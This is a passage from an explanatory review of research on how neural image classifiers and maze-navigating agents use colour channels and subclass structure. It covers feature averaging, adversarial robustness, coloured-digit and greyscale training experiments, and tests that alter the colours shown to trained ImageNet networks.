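|---|---|---|---|
| One average per label | $\sqrt{d/k}$ | 17.5 | 1.8 |
| One per cluster, no threshold | $\sqrt{2d/(k+2)}$ | 22.6 | 2.5 |
| One per cluster, threshold $d/2$ | $\sqrt d/2$ | 27.7 | 27.7 |
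| One per cluster, altered activation with $p\ge2$ | $\sqrt{d/2}$ | 39.2 | 39.2 |

The network with thresholds falls short of 39.2 because changing the example in the direction opposite to its own centre can turn off the only active unit, which leaves the output at zero.

On real images, the altered activation improved robustness, though perhaps not for the reason the theory gives. Min and Vidal trained networks with 500 hidden units to tell even from odd handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset. Networks with higher $p$ kept more of their accuracy under attack and were slightly more accurate on unaltered images. Their units did not learn individual digits, but their activations varied more across images than those of the ReLU network. Min and Vidal suspect that this variety accounts for the gain.

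### Labelling the subclasses

As a remedy, Li and colleagues propose keeping the ReLU and changing the labels. They train a network with $k$ outputs to name the cluster, then get the plus-or-minus answer by comparing the total probability of the plus clusters with that of the minus clusters. In the two-label task, a dog and a cat both raised the same output. With separate labels, a dog raises the "dog" output and lowers the "cat" output, so the two no longer push a unit's weights in the same direction. They prove that each unit's weights then approach a multiple of a single centre, $\lambda\mu_j/d$. The resulting classifier withstands changes proportional to $\sqrt d$, the best possible apart from a constant factor.

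Finer labels alone do not force this separation. Li and colleagues give a counterexample where the weights for each output are the sum of all the centres under the same broad label, with the output's own centre counted twice. At a dog centre, the "dog" output is $2d$, the outputs for other animals are $d$ and the rest are zero. This network classifies every cluster correctly with almost zero loss, but the distance to the boundary is $2\sqrt{d/(k+6)}$, which is 27.7 for ten clusters and 3.5 for a thousand. So the remedy also depends on gradient descent, which starts from small weights and ends at the separated solution rather than this one.

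In simulations with ten clusters and 1,000 examples, the weights behaved as both theorems predict. After training with two labels, each unit was about equally aligned with all five cluster centres under its label, while after training with ten labels, each unit was aligned with one centre.

Li and colleagues then used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They merged the first five classes (aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer) under one label and the other five under another. They took a deep network already trained on CIFAR-10, replaced its last layer with the two-layer network of the theory, and trained only those two layers. They used each class's average activation in the layer below as its centre. The network trained with two labels again averaged, so its units responded to both aeroplanes and deer, while the network trained with all ten labels mostly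 kept the classes apart.

This test starts from a network already trained on the same photographs, and that training may have helped form the clusters. The result was similar with image representations from CLIP, a model that learned by matching images with captions, so the effect doesn't depend on CIFAR-10 training in the lower layers. Neither test shows whether units in those lower layers also average subclasses.

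To test robustness in complete networks, Li and colleagues trained an 18-layer network from scratch on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, with either two labels or ten. They converted the ten-label outputs into two-label answers so that the results were comparable. The networks trained on ten labels kept more accuracy as the attacks grew stronger, whether the attack limited the total length of the change or the change to each pixel value. This agrees with the theory but doesn't isolate feature averaging as the cause, because the researchers did not examine the units of these networks, and ten labels also give a network more information to learn from.

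Adversarial training, in which the network learns from deliberately altered examples, can partly replace missing subclass labels. On the simulated clusters, it worked best with alterations of length 40, close to half the distance between centres. It separated the clusters less cleanly than training with ten labels did, and the network was slightly less robust.

### How far the assumptions reach

The proofs require far more input dimensions than images have. Li and colleagues assume that $d$ is at least of order $k^{10}$. Ignoring the constant factor, ten clusters would need ten billion inputs, and a 32 × 32-pixel colour image would allow only two clusters. Frei and colleagues use a milder condition, but it still requires about 50 million inputs for ten orthogonal clusters with the same noise. Averaging appeared in simulations with 3,072 inputs, so it evidently needs far fewer inputs than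 the proofs require.

The proven bounds on robustness are also loose. With balanced labels, the proofs guarantee that a change of length $4\sqrt{d/k}$ can make the averaged network fail, and that the network trained on cluster labels withstands changes of up to $\sqrt d/10$. The first length is smaller than the second only if there are more than 1,600 clusters. With ten clusters, the evidence that the network trained on cluster labels is more robust comes from the idealised distances in the table and from experiments.

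Orthogonality is harder to reconcile with photographs. Pixel values are never negative, so two raw images are orthogonal only if at least one of them is zero at every position where they are compared. Subtracting the average image helps. Min and Vidal found that after this step, MNIST images of different digits had small or negative cosines, while images of the same digit usually had large positive ones. Li and colleagues still saw averaging when centres had cosines of up to 0.009, but dogs and cats probably overlap far more. Li and colleagues also saw averaging when the lengths of the centres ranged from 0.6 to 1.4 times the standard length.

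Li and colleagues report that averaging also requires both small starting weights and small steps during training. Using 50,000 examples instead of 1,000 did not eliminate averaging. Larger starting weights wouldn't necessarily make the network robust, because the theorem of Frei and colleagues holds for any starting weights from which training reaches a low enough loss.

A more recent paper, *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (Town, Lewis and colleagues, 2026), shows that averaging need not include every input under a label. Its networks predict numbers instead of labels, from single orthogonal inputs with no noise around them. When the starting weights are very small, the loss stays level for long periods and then drops suddenly. At each drop, one more unit becomes active and fits a group of inputs at once. These are the inputs that activated the unit at its random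 start, have targets of the matching sign and are not yet fitted.

A unit in this setting still blends several inputs, but chance determines which ones. Noise explains why this differs from the result of Li and colleagues. If a cluster is a single point and that point doesn't activate a unit at the start, the point never affects the unit's weights. In a noisy cluster, some examples activate the unit anyway and pull its weights towards the rest of the cluster.

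In a study cited by Li and colleagues, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt found that single units in CLIP, a large model, also respond to several unrelated concepts. They used these combinations to design misleading pictures. For one picture, generated from a description of a cat with elephants and a sign, CLIP gave "dog" a probability of 65 per cent and "cat" 35 per cent. CLIP learned from captions rather than from a few broad labels, so the theorem doesn't directly explain its units.

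### Subclasses and colour channels

The theorem is about subclasses, so it applies to colour channels only by analogy. In both cases, the gradient adds up contributions that the task does not require the network to separate. However, the effect on robustness is reversed, because an example belongs to only one subclass while every colour image has all three channels.

Spreading weight over the three colour channels made the previous section's white-pixel classifier more robust, because every channel added to the output. But adding the centres of other subclasses to a unit's weights does not change its output for a dog, because the dog matches only one centre. It does make the weight vector longer, so the unit becomes more sensitive to changes that have nothing to do with dogs.

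The same distinction helps to reconcile feature averaging with Shah and colleagues' experiments on stacked images, where networks could ignore the photographs because every image also contained a digit. In the feature-averaging case, a network that ignored one of the clusters would get that cluster's examples wrong, and the loss would push it to include them.

Feature averaging could apply to colour more directly when subclasses differ in colour. Suppose one label covers pure red objects, (1, 0, 0), and pure green ones, (0, 1, 0). A one-pixel unit whose weights are the sum of the two, (1, 1, 0), outputs 1 for either colour and 2 for yellow, which neither kind of object has. This example has only three inputs, so it is far outside the theorem's conditions, but it shows how a unit can respond most strongly to something that was not in its training data.

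## Experiments that control the colours a network is trained on

A network trained only on green digits can classify green digits almost perfectly but red ones no better than chance. Elavarthi, Lee and Ralescu (2023) found this in *On the Ability of CNNs to Extract Color-Invariant Intensity-Based Features* by training identical networks on differently coloured copies of the same images. Because researchers control what each colour channel contains in such experiments, they can test the theory of channel weights on networks with several layers.

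### Green, single-colour and banded digits

Elavarthi and colleagues made three coloured versions of the MNIST digits, which are originally grey on black. In the first, they put each digit's pixel values into the green channel and left red and blue at zero. In the second, they picked one of the three channels at random for each image. In the third, they cut each image into three horizontal bands and put each band into a different channel, in random order. In all three versions, the colours are independent of the digit.

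They trained one network on each version for 50 passes through the data. All three networks had the same starting weights and design, with three convolutional layers and about 1.5 million weights. They then repeated the experiment with FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing and footwear, also in ten classes.

| Training images | Accuracy on green | On one random channel | On three bands |
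|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, green | 99% | 40% | 21% |
| Digits, one random channel | 98% | 99% | 97% |
| Digits, three bands | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Clothing, green | 91% | 49% | 25% |
| Clothing, one random channel | 91% | 90% | 85% |
| Clothing, three bands | 91% | 90% | 91% |

The green-trained digit network's 40 per cent accuracy comes mostly from the green images. These make up about a third of the test, and at 99 per cent accuracy they contribute 33 points. The red and blue images make up the other two thirds but contribute only 7 points, so the network's accuracy on them was about 10 per cent, which is chance level for ten digits.

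The same calculation gives 28 per cent for red and blue clothing, well above chance. Clothing fills more of the picture than a pen stroke does, so even a distorted response might be enough to tell trousers from a boot. But the result depends on the architecture. Elavarthi and colleagues also trained three standard networks on green images, and the networks' scores imply accuracies on red and blue images of 9 to 25 per cent for digits and 9 to 19 per cent for clothing. One of the three, VGG16, was at chance on both.

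The wrong answers were also confident. On the random-channel digits, the green-trained network gave its wrong answers an average probability of 0.93 to 0.96, depending on the digit. On the banded images, its wrong answers were on average more confident than its right ones for five of the ten digits. Discarding low-confidence answers would not have caught the failures. The network was right most often on fours and least often on zeros, as one would expect if it answered "four" to many of the pictures it couldn't classify correctly.

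### Why a blank channel keeps its random weights

One explanation is that when a channel is zero in every training image, the gradient for its first-layer weights is also zero. Without weight decay, the red and blue weights therefore keep their random starting values however long training lasts.

If the one-pixel linear model starts with weights of (0.3, −0.1, 0.2) and is trained on pure green, (0, 1, 0), with a target of 1, its weights end at (0.3, 1, 0.2). Its output is then 1 for green, 0.3 for red and 0.2 for blue. The red and blue outputs come entirely from the random starting weights.

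In the full network, a red digit passes through random kernels. These probably preserve much of its shape, but the later layers were trained on the activations of trained green kernels, and the random kernels produce patterns that did not occur in training. Weight decay would not help, because it would shrink the unused weights towards zero until the red digit had almost no effect on the activations.

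This explanation is an inference, because Elavarthi and colleagues did not examine the weights. They conclude only that a filter that extracts a shape in one colour may not extract it in another. The explanation also depends on blank channels entering the network as exact zeros. Some pipelines rescale pixel values to between −1 and 1, so a blank channel becomes a constant −1. Training then changes the red weights, but all those in a kernel get the same update, apart from effects at the image border. The random pattern within the kernel remains, so the network should still have trouble classifying red digits.

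The other two training sets avoid the problem because every channel carries part of a digit in some of the images. The network trained on single colours scored 97 per cent on banded digits, which is more surprising because none of its training images contained two colours. A likely reason is that its kernels are only three pixels wide. At nearly every position a kernel lies inside a single band, so the first layer receives unfamiliar colour combinations only along the two borders. The drop from 90 to 85 per cent on clothing suggests that those borders, or the later layers that combine the bands, still cause some errors.

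### Yellow lines in a maze

With the green digits, the network could learn only from the green channel. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze experiment, it could learn to use either red or green, and which one it used varied with the random seed.

The experiment followed up a result from Di Langosco and colleagues, who had trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze and then offered them a yellow gem and a red line. The agents reliably went to the gem, as if they had learned the colour of the goal and ignored its shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek noticed that the comparison was uneven. The set-up shrank the picture from 512 to 64 pixels a side, which erased the line about half the time but the gem only a fifth of the time. They rebuilt the task with small mazes without dead ends and objects whose channel values were all either 0 or 255.

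These are reinforcement-learning agents, not classifiers. The network receives a picture of the maze and outputs a move, and it learns from a reward for reaching the line instead of from labelled images. The point about first-layer weights still applies because the input goes through convolutional layers, but the agent's moves determine which pictures it trains on.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents that differed only in the seed and tested each on the same 1,000 new mazes. They recorded how long each agent took, because an agent that wanders at random has no meaningful preference. A trained agent took about 4 steps on average, and a random one took 96. They also recorded which object the agent reached first. An agent heading for one object steps on the other by accident about 20 per cent of the time, so they treated 80 per cent as a full preference.

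Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original result. When a green line replaced the red one, many of the same agents chose the line, while others still chose the gem. With a blue line, some agents could no longer navigate.

Changing the line's colour had apparently turned a preference for colour into a preference for shape. The colour channels explain this, because yellow is red plus green. On a black background, a yellow line therefore looks the same as a red line in the red grid and the same as a green line in the green grid. The table shows what should happen on a black background if an agent uses only one channel.

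| Channel the agent uses | Red line or yellow gem | Green line or yellow gem | Blue line or yellow gem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Both visible; the line matches training | Only the gem visible | Only the gem visible |
| Green | Only the gem visible | Both visible; the line matches training | Only the gem visible |

An agent that uses the green channel goes to the gem in the first test because it cannot see the red line. In the second test it goes to the line, which looks identical in the green channel to the goal it trained on. Neither choice reflects a general preference between colour and shape. The agent has learned something about shape, since it must tell a line from a gem in the second test, but this can only affect its choice when the line appears in the green channel.

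The first mazes had textured backgrounds whose colours were unevenly spread over the channels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected this was why the red and green lines gave such different results. They trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, and the results of the two tests were then much more similar. In a direct choice between a red and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly. Many had no strong preference, which suggests that they had learned to use both channels, much as the linear model spreads its weight across channels.

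The channel account also implies that an agent that uses green should choose the green line over the red line, and the yellow gem over the red line, while an agent that uses red should choose the red line both times. Across the 100 agents, preference between the two lines accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in preference between the yellow gem and the red line (an R² of 0.56). This relationship is clear, but weaker than Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned both the shape and a colour.

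Another of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results fits the account badly. They trained 100 agents to reach a red line on black, which is visible only in the red channel, and expected all of them to choose a yellow line over a red gem. About half chose the gem. They don't explain this result, but they note elsewhere that these agents may treat green and blue lines as walls. If so, the green in the yellow line could have led some agents to avoid it.

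### Rare outcomes and underspecification

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. A white line is visible in all three colour channels, so an agent can learn to solve the task in more ways.

A few agents behaved unlike nearly all the others. Two had no preference between a white line and a yellow one, as if they ignored blue. One did worse than a random agent whenever both lines used a single channel. Another navigated well in every test and had no colour preference at all. Only one of the 512 agents strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Searching 22 measurements on 512 agents will turn up some extremes, so these oddities are partly a product of the search. But each measurement used 1,000 mazes, so a strong preference in a single agent is unlikely to be a sampling error.

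This is called underspecification. Many solutions fit the training data equally well, and which one the network learns depends on chance. A test on more data of the same kind can't detect this, because all the solutions do well on it. As Ramanauskas and Şimşek point out, D'Amour and colleagues had already found in several other domains that retraining a model with a new seed can change its behaviour under distribution shift without changing its ordinary test score.

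The linear account of seed dependence, in which part of the random starting weights remains after training, may also explain the seed dependence in the maze. The experiment can't confirm this, because the seed changed the training mazes as well as the starting weights. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also warn that their simple environment may be too uniform for agents to learn anything that generalises, and that real images rarely contain pure one- or two-channel colours.

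### When colour and shape both predict the label

Red and green were equally easy ways to find the yellow line. The random initialisation matters much less when a network can use either colour or shape, because one is easier to use than the other.

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) built a training set of simple coloured shapes in three classes. Colour, shape, size and orientation always changed together, so a network could get a perfect score using any one of them. In the test images, the four properties varied independently. A network that uses only colour scores 100 per cent when colour defines the correct answer and 33.3 per cent when shape does, because colour and shape agree by chance in a third of the images.

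All three architectures scored nearly 100 per cent on colour. Two of them, a vision transformer and a network with no convolutional layers, scored 33.3 per cent on everything else, so the preference for colour doesn't come from convolution. The third, a convolutional network called ResNet20, also made some use of size, shape and orientation. Scimeca and colleagues repeated the training from ten random starts and saw little variation.

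They measured the complexity of each property by looking for the smallest version of ResNet20 that could learn to name it with less than 1 per cent training error. Colour needed about 1,200 weights, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. Even a network with 273,000 weights could not learn orientation to that standard. This ranking broadly matches the order of preference and agrees with the simplicity bias that Shah and colleagues found with stacked images.

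Solutions based on colour also seem to occupy more of the space of possible weights. Scimeca and colleagues took networks that relied on shape, size or orientation, disturbed their weights by increasing amounts and retrained them on the ambiguous images. With larger disturbances, these networks increasingly ended up relying on colour, while networks that already relied on colour continued to do so.

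The preferences were weaker on photographs of faces. When ethnicity, gender and age all predicted the label, networks tended to classify by ethnicity, which Scimeca and colleagues interpreted as a preference for skin colour. But ethnicity labels also correlate with facial shape, and none of the three properties explained all of the networks' accuracy.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, asked whether the preference is already present before training. They generated 100,000 images that combined ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. To find out what a network's activations contained, they froze its weights and trained a linear classifier to identify the shape, texture or colour from the activations.

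In untrained networks with random weights, this classifier could already identify colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer. It was less accurate for shape and least accurate for texture, but well above chance for both. Hermann and Lampinen then trained networks on labels that colour and shape predicted equally well. After training, the classifier identified colour almost perfectly and shape much less accurately. In two layers of AlexNet, it identified shape less accurately than before training, even though shape predicted every label. When shape and texture were the two predictors, the trained networks favoured shape. In both cases, the networks favoured the feature that was easier to identify before training.

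Shape survives in untrained networks. This suggests that the random red kernels in a network trained on green digits still pass on the shape of a red digit, and that the network fails on red digits because its later layers never learned to use what those kernels pass on.

A network's activations can contain information that doesn't affect its answer. In a separate experiment without images, Hermann and Lampinen tested which information networks use. A simple feature and a complicated one each predicted the label with some errors. The complicated feature was right 90 per cent of the time, but networks relied more on the simple one even when it was right only 80 per cent of the time.

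Together with the maze results, these experiments show that networks learn to use a property from nearly every random start when it allows a much simpler rule, as colour did here. If two channels carry the same signal in the same form, which one a network uses can depend on the random seed, and some networks use both.

### Training on greyscale photographs

Classifiers of photographs don't necessarily need colour, even though colour has an advantage over shape in artificial images. In *Pre-Training on Grayscale ImageNet Improves Medical Image Classification*, Xie and Richmond (2018) trained a standard classifier on ImageNet photographs converted to greyscale and found no significant loss of accuracy. *Our Deep CNN Face Matchers Have Developed Achromatopsia* reports that face-matching networks trained only on greyscale images were essentially as accurate on colour images as those trained in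 colour.

Training on grey prepares a network for colour, though training on green doesn't prepare it for red, because a grey image puts the same values into all three channels and so training adjusts all three sets of weights. Any colour is the sum of a grey part and a remainder. For the mustard pixel (200, 180, 40), the grey part is (140, 140, 140) and the remainder is (60, 40, −100). Grey training changes how the weights respond to the grey part, but the response to the remainder depends only on the differences between the channel weights, which grey training leaves at their starting values.

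Brightness accounts for about 90 per cent of the variance in ImageNet. The grey part makes up 79 per cent of the mustard pixel's squared length, but only a third of a pure red pixel's. So a network trained on grey digits might well have trouble with red ones, even if a network trained on grey photographs copes with ordinary colour photographs.

The order of training can matter too. Marin Vogelsang, Lukas Vogelsang, Priti Gupta and colleagues studied this in *Impact of early visual experience on later usage of color cues* (2024) to understand human development. Newborns have poor colour vision, but children who gain sight later through cataract surgery start with good colour vision. The Hindu's *Brains that don't see in greyscale first over-rely on colours* (2024) describes tests in which such patients, aged 8 to 26, recognised colour pictures well but struggled with greyscale ones.

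MIT News' *Study explains why the brain can robustly recognize images, even without color* describes an experiment that trained AlexNet on four sequences of images: grey throughout, colour throughout, grey then colour, and colour then grey. The network trained on grey then colour recognised both greyscale and colour images and was robust to other colour changes. The network trained only on colour did poorly on greyscale images and on images with altered hues.

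Accounts differ on how well the network trained on colour images and then on greyscale ones performed. MIT News reports that it was worse at greyscale images than the network trained on greyscale first, while Yale Scientific's *Hue's the Thing…* reports that it became very good at greyscale images but lost accuracy on colour ones.

A follow-up gives a possible reason. In *Computationally Probing the Role of Time‐Limited Neuronal Plasticity in Early Visual Development*, Vogelsang, Vogelsang and Sinha (2025) trained AlexNet on more than a million ImageNet photographs for 100 passes, with three random starts for each training sequence. The mixed sequences switched between grey and colour halfway through. Networks trained on grey and then colour again generalised better than those trained on colour throughout or on colour and then grey. The colour-then-grey network varied far more between runs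 than the others did, so a single run could be misleading.

In the same study, networks trained only on grey images also generalised well, which weakens the case for following grey with colour. In object recognition tests, much of the benefit seems to come from keeping colour out of early training. The later colour phase mattered only for certain groups of images and for tasks other than recognition.

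Early training on grey images has a lasting effect because the network can already classify images when colour is introduced. Its errors are then smaller, so the gradient changes the weights less. Smaller training steps should preserve even more of what the network learned from grey images, and Vogelsang, Vogelsang and Sinha found that they did. When they cut the step size at the switch to colour, 86 of the 96 first-layer kernels ended up less tuned to colour than with a constant step size. Accuracy improved only slightly.

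In *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction*, Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues (2025) trained networks first on grey, blurred photographs and then on sharp colour ones. When tested on pictures of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin, these networks classified by shape more often than networks trained only on sharp colour photographs. Because the first phase removed both colour and fine detail, the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from removing colour.

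### When grey training follows colour training

Training on grey has the opposite effect if the network has already learned from colour images. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Kernel-Aware Regularization Model for Chromatic-Robust Detection*, studied object detectors, which draw boxes around objects as well as naming them. They further trained 50 copies of each of four pretrained YOLO detectors on greyscale photographs and another 50 on colour ones. The colour-trained copies worked reasonably well on greyscale images. The grey-trained copies did much worse on colour images than on grey ones, and their scores varied widely from run to run.

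Wang and colleagues report one detector's scores by object size, on a scale from 0 to 1. On small objects in colour images, the version trained on grey images scored 0.379 and the version trained on colour images scored 0.481.

The problem was traced to first-layer kernels that compare colours. The weights of such a kernel nearly cancel across the three channels, so it outputs almost nothing for a grey image. In one pretrained detector, 10 of the 32 first-layer kernels were of this kind.

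The next step in these networks is batch normalisation, which divides each kernel's output by its standard deviation, as estimated during training. After training on grey images, the estimated variance for the colour-comparing kernels had fallen by orders of magnitude. When the network is then shown colour images, these kernels respond again, and the network divides their output by a number that is far too small. If the variance has fallen by a factor of 10,000, the same colour signal would come out 100 times as large, although a small constant added to the variance limits the effect.

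In one of the detectors, 10 to 12 kernels collapsed in this way, depending on the run. Runs with 11 or 12 collapsed kernels scored lower on colour images than runs with 10. Wang and colleagues caution that later layers probably also contribute to the variation. Changing the training to limit the number of colour-comparing kernels removed most of the difference between grey and colour scores, which supports their explanation.

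The mechanism could also explain why networks trained only on grey images do better than those pretrained on colour. Their channel weights start at random, and the three weights at each position seldom cancel across a whole kernel. Pretraining on colour produces many kernels in which the weights do cancel.

The results for the colour-trained networks are harder to reconcile. The YOLO detectors coped with greyscale images, but AlexNet did poorly on them. The networks differ in task and architecture, and their training images may also have differed. Vogelsang, Vogelsang and Sinha altered AlexNet's training images only by cropping and flipping, while standard recipes for training detectors often vary the colours at random.

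### From artificial images to photographs

Controlled training can establish causes that tests on a finished classifier can't. Elavarthi and colleagues trained three networks to classify digits, using the same design, starting weights and digits, and varied only the colours of the training images. On the random-channel test, one network scored 40 per cent and the other two scored 99 per cent, so the difference must come from the training colours.

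The size of such a gap is weak evidence about classifiers of photographs. A green digit is zero in the red and blue channels, while the three channels of an ordinary photograph are strongly correlated. Training on photographs therefore adjusts the weights for all three channels, rather than leaving some at their random initial values. Colour is also an unusually good shortcut in artificial images, because each object has one flat colour on a plain background. In photographs, a bus may be yellow or red and in sun or shade, so a rule based on its colour is more complicated and less reliable.

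Chance could still affect how a photograph classifier divides its weight among channels that carry nearly the same information. To test this, researchers would have to train many copies from different random seeds and alter one channel at a time in each. Wang and colleagues trained 400 copies, which is enough for such a test, but they compared only grey images with colour ones.

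## Tests that change the colours shown to a trained classifier

Classifiers trained on colour photographs usually make more mistakes on greyscale ones. Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, tested VGG-M, an early network with five convolutional layers, on the same ImageNet photographs in colour and in greyscale. Its highest-scoring label was wrong for 27.5 per cent of the colour images and 51.1 per cent of the greyscale ones (the top-1 error). The correct label was missing from its top five labels for 10.1 and 26.4 per cent, respectively.

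These tests change only the images, so researchers can run them on any trained classifier. However, researchers don't control the training as they did in the coloured-digit experiments.

### Greyscale photographs

Newer networks lose less accuracy when colour is removed. De and Pedersen, in *Impact of Colour on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, tested 39 convolutional networks on 49,101 ImageNet photographs. They removed colour by setting saturation to zero, which sets all three channels of each pixel to the largest of their values, so the mustard pixel (200, 180, 40) becomes (200, 200, 200). Accuracy fell from 56.7 to 32.6 per cent for AlexNet, from 78.3 to 67.4 per cent for a ResNet, and from 84.8 to 79.7 per cent for EfficientNet-B7, a much more recent design. AlexNet lost 43 per cent of its correct answers and EfficientNet-B7 only 6 per cent. The networks differ in size, image resolution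 and training recipe, so the comparison doesn't show which of these led to the smaller loss.

Funt and Zhu (2018), in *Does Colour Really Matter?*, concluded that colour is useful but far from crucial. They report that the error rate of ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, increased "by only 12%" from full colour to greyscale. The abstract doesn't specify whether this is a relative increase or an increase of 12 percentage points. If the error on colour images is 24 per cent, which is typical of ResNet-50, the greyscale error would be about 27 per cent in the first case and 36 per cent in the second. The abstract also doesn't specify whether Funt and Zhu retrained the network on greyscale images, but it contrasts a "full-colour classifier" with a "grayscale classifier", which suggests two separately trained networks. An error of 27 per cent would fit that reading, while 36 per cent would be close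 to what De and Pedersen found for a ResNet without retraining.

Testing a colour-trained network on greyscale images measures how much that network uses colour, while training a second network on greyscale images measures how much the task requires it. Xie and Richmond's greyscale-trained ImageNet classifier was about as accurate as one trained in colour, so the task requires very little colour information. Yet De and Pedersen's colour-trained networks all lost between 4 and 24 percentage points of accuracy when tested on greyscale images. Both results can hold because training gives weight to any signal that reduces the loss, even one the network could have done without.

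Funt and Zhu also looked at images that the full-colour classifier got right and the greyscale one got wrong. In some, the object's own colour was crucial. But they suggest that colour may matter even more for separating an object from its background and for working out which of two objects is in front.

### Why flowers suffer more than pets

The drop in accuracy from removing colour varies far more between datasets than one would expect from these ImageNet figures. Singh and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet from scratch on each of six photograph collections. They then tested each network on the originals, greyscale copies, and copies with the three colour channels rotated, which turns mustard into violet.

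| Dataset | Classes | Original | Greyscale | Channels rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 (animals and vehicles) | 10 | 70.3% | 64.1% | 52.5% |
| Oxford Pets (cat and dog breeds) | 37 | 68.6% | 47.8% | 31.8% |
| CIFAR-100 (small mixed photographs) | 100 | 59.1% | 29.9% | 22.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 40.9% | 19.4% | 15.5% |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 200 | 61.4% | 12.4% | 6.0% |
| Oxford Flowers | 102 | 92.0% | 16.9% | 9.7% |

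(The published table labels the Tiny ImageNet row "STL-10", evidently by mistake.)

Singh and colleagues noticed that accuracy fell least on the datasets with few classes, and proposed studying the effect of the number of classes further. That number can't be the whole explanation, because CIFAR-100 and Oxford Flowers have almost the same number of classes, yet the network kept half of its accuracy on greyscale CIFAR-100 images and less than a fifth on greyscale Oxford Flowers images. Flower and bird species often have similar shapes and different colours, so colour is probably more useful for telling them apart.

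The size of the change to the pixels doesn't explain the pattern either. Greyscale conversion moved STL-10 and Tiny ImageNet equally far from their originals, by 0.06 on the Jensen–Shannon measure described earlier, but the network kept 91 per cent of its accuracy on STL-10 and 47 per cent on Tiny ImageNet. However, this measure compares the overall distribution of values in each channel, so it can miss unfamiliar combinations of colours within an image.

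The results depended less on the network than on the dataset. Two other standard architectures behaved much like the ResNet, as did BagNet-9, which processes the image only in patches nine pixels wide and cannot use an object's overall shape.

The flower result also shows that inferring what a task needs from what one network uses can be misleading. Singh and colleagues took a network already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on colour photographs of flowers. It classified 64.8 per cent of the greyscale flowers correctly, compared with only 16.9 per cent for the network trained from scratch. Greyscale flowers therefore contain enough information for a score of at least 64.8 per cent.

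### Which classes fail when the channels rotate

The effect of changing colours varies greatly between classes, which can't be seen in an average over the whole dataset. In *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019) rotated the red, green and blue channels of ImageNet photographs that VGG16, a 16-layer network, had classified correctly. They did this in both possible directions, one of which turns mustard into violet and the other into turquoise. The table gives the average share of images that the network still classified correctly.

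| Class | Images | Still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Redbone (a reddish-brown hound) | 31 | 0% |
| Potpie | 28 | 0% |
| Pizza | 35 | 1% |
| Orange | 35 | 1% |
| School bus | 42 | 8% |
| Minivan | 21 | 83% |
| Tractor | 37 | 96% |
| African chameleon | 40 | 96% |
| Weimaraner (a grey dog) | 44 | 97% |
| Sealyham terrier (a white dog) | 39 | 99% |
| Zebra | 47 | 100% |

For 80 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the network lost at least three quarters of its correct answers. The 19 worst-affected classes are ten dog breeds, seven foods, the goldfinch and rapeseed, a crop with bright yellow flowers. Of the 19 least affected, 14 are manufactured objects, such as photocopiers, safes and electric fans.

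Singh and colleagues cite experiments by Tanaka and Presnell that found a similar division in people. Colour helped them recognise objects with a characteristic colour, such as fruit, but had little effect for objects such as aeroplanes. American school buses, though manufactured, also have a characteristic colour, because nearly all of them are yellow. Minivans come in many colours, so a network that relied on any one colour to recognise them would get many training images wrong.

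Wagner and colleagues found the same contrast with a different method. For each image, they searched for the smallest set of pixel values that preserved the network's prediction, treating the three colour channels separately. The remaining parts of the school bus images were mostly yellow, while those of the minivan images were mostly edges, often without the car's original colour.

However, the class percentages partly measure how colourful the objects are. Rotation leaves a grey pixel such as (140, 140, 140) unchanged, so it hardly alters a zebra or a white terrier, while a redbone turns violet or turquoise. A network could rely heavily on zebras being black and white and still pass this test. Tractors are better evidence that a network can ignore colour, because many are brightly painted and rotation changes them a lot.

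The result for a class probably also depends on how similar other classes are to it. ImageNet contains more than a hundred dog breeds, some of which differ mainly in their coats. A network that gets the breed wrong when the coat colour changes may still recognise a dog, but naming the wrong breed lowers the percentage as much as naming something that isn't a dog. The samples are also small. For minivans, the network kept 15 of 21 correct answers under one rotation and 20 under the other.

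### Removing one or two channels

De and Pedersen also set one or two channels to zero. The table gives the resulting accuracies for seven of their networks, with the greyscale scores for comparison.

| Network | Original | Greyscale | No red | No green | No blue | Blue only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.7% | 32.6% | 12.8% | 4.2% | 23.3% | 0.9% |
| VGG19 | 72.4% | 57.3% | 47.5% | 25.2% | 56.2% | 9.6% |
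| GoogleNet | 69.8% | 58.9% | 52.6% | 52.5% | 60.3% | 22.6% |
| MobileNet | 71.9% | 56.4% | 49.0% | 33.2% | 55.6% | 9.9% |
| DenseNet | 77.1% | 66.1% | 60.7% | 49.1% | 68.6% | 18.6% |
| ResNet | 78.3% | 67.4% | 60.6% | 48.6% | 67.0% | 18.6% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.8% | 79.7% | 79.8% | 76.1% | 81.9% | 61.6% |

In all 39 networks, removing blue did the least damage and removing green did the most, although green and red were nearly tied for GoogleNet. If chance decided which channel a photograph classifier relied on, as it seemed to for the maze-running agents, removing red or blue should have done the most damage in some of these networks. Something they share, most likely the photographs, must favour this order.

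The order doesn't prove that the networks rely most on green values, because differences in how common each colour cast is in the training pictures would produce the same order. Removing blue gives a picture a yellow cast, like that of lamplight or a sunset, and both are common in training pictures. Removing green gives it a magenta cast, which is rare in photographs.

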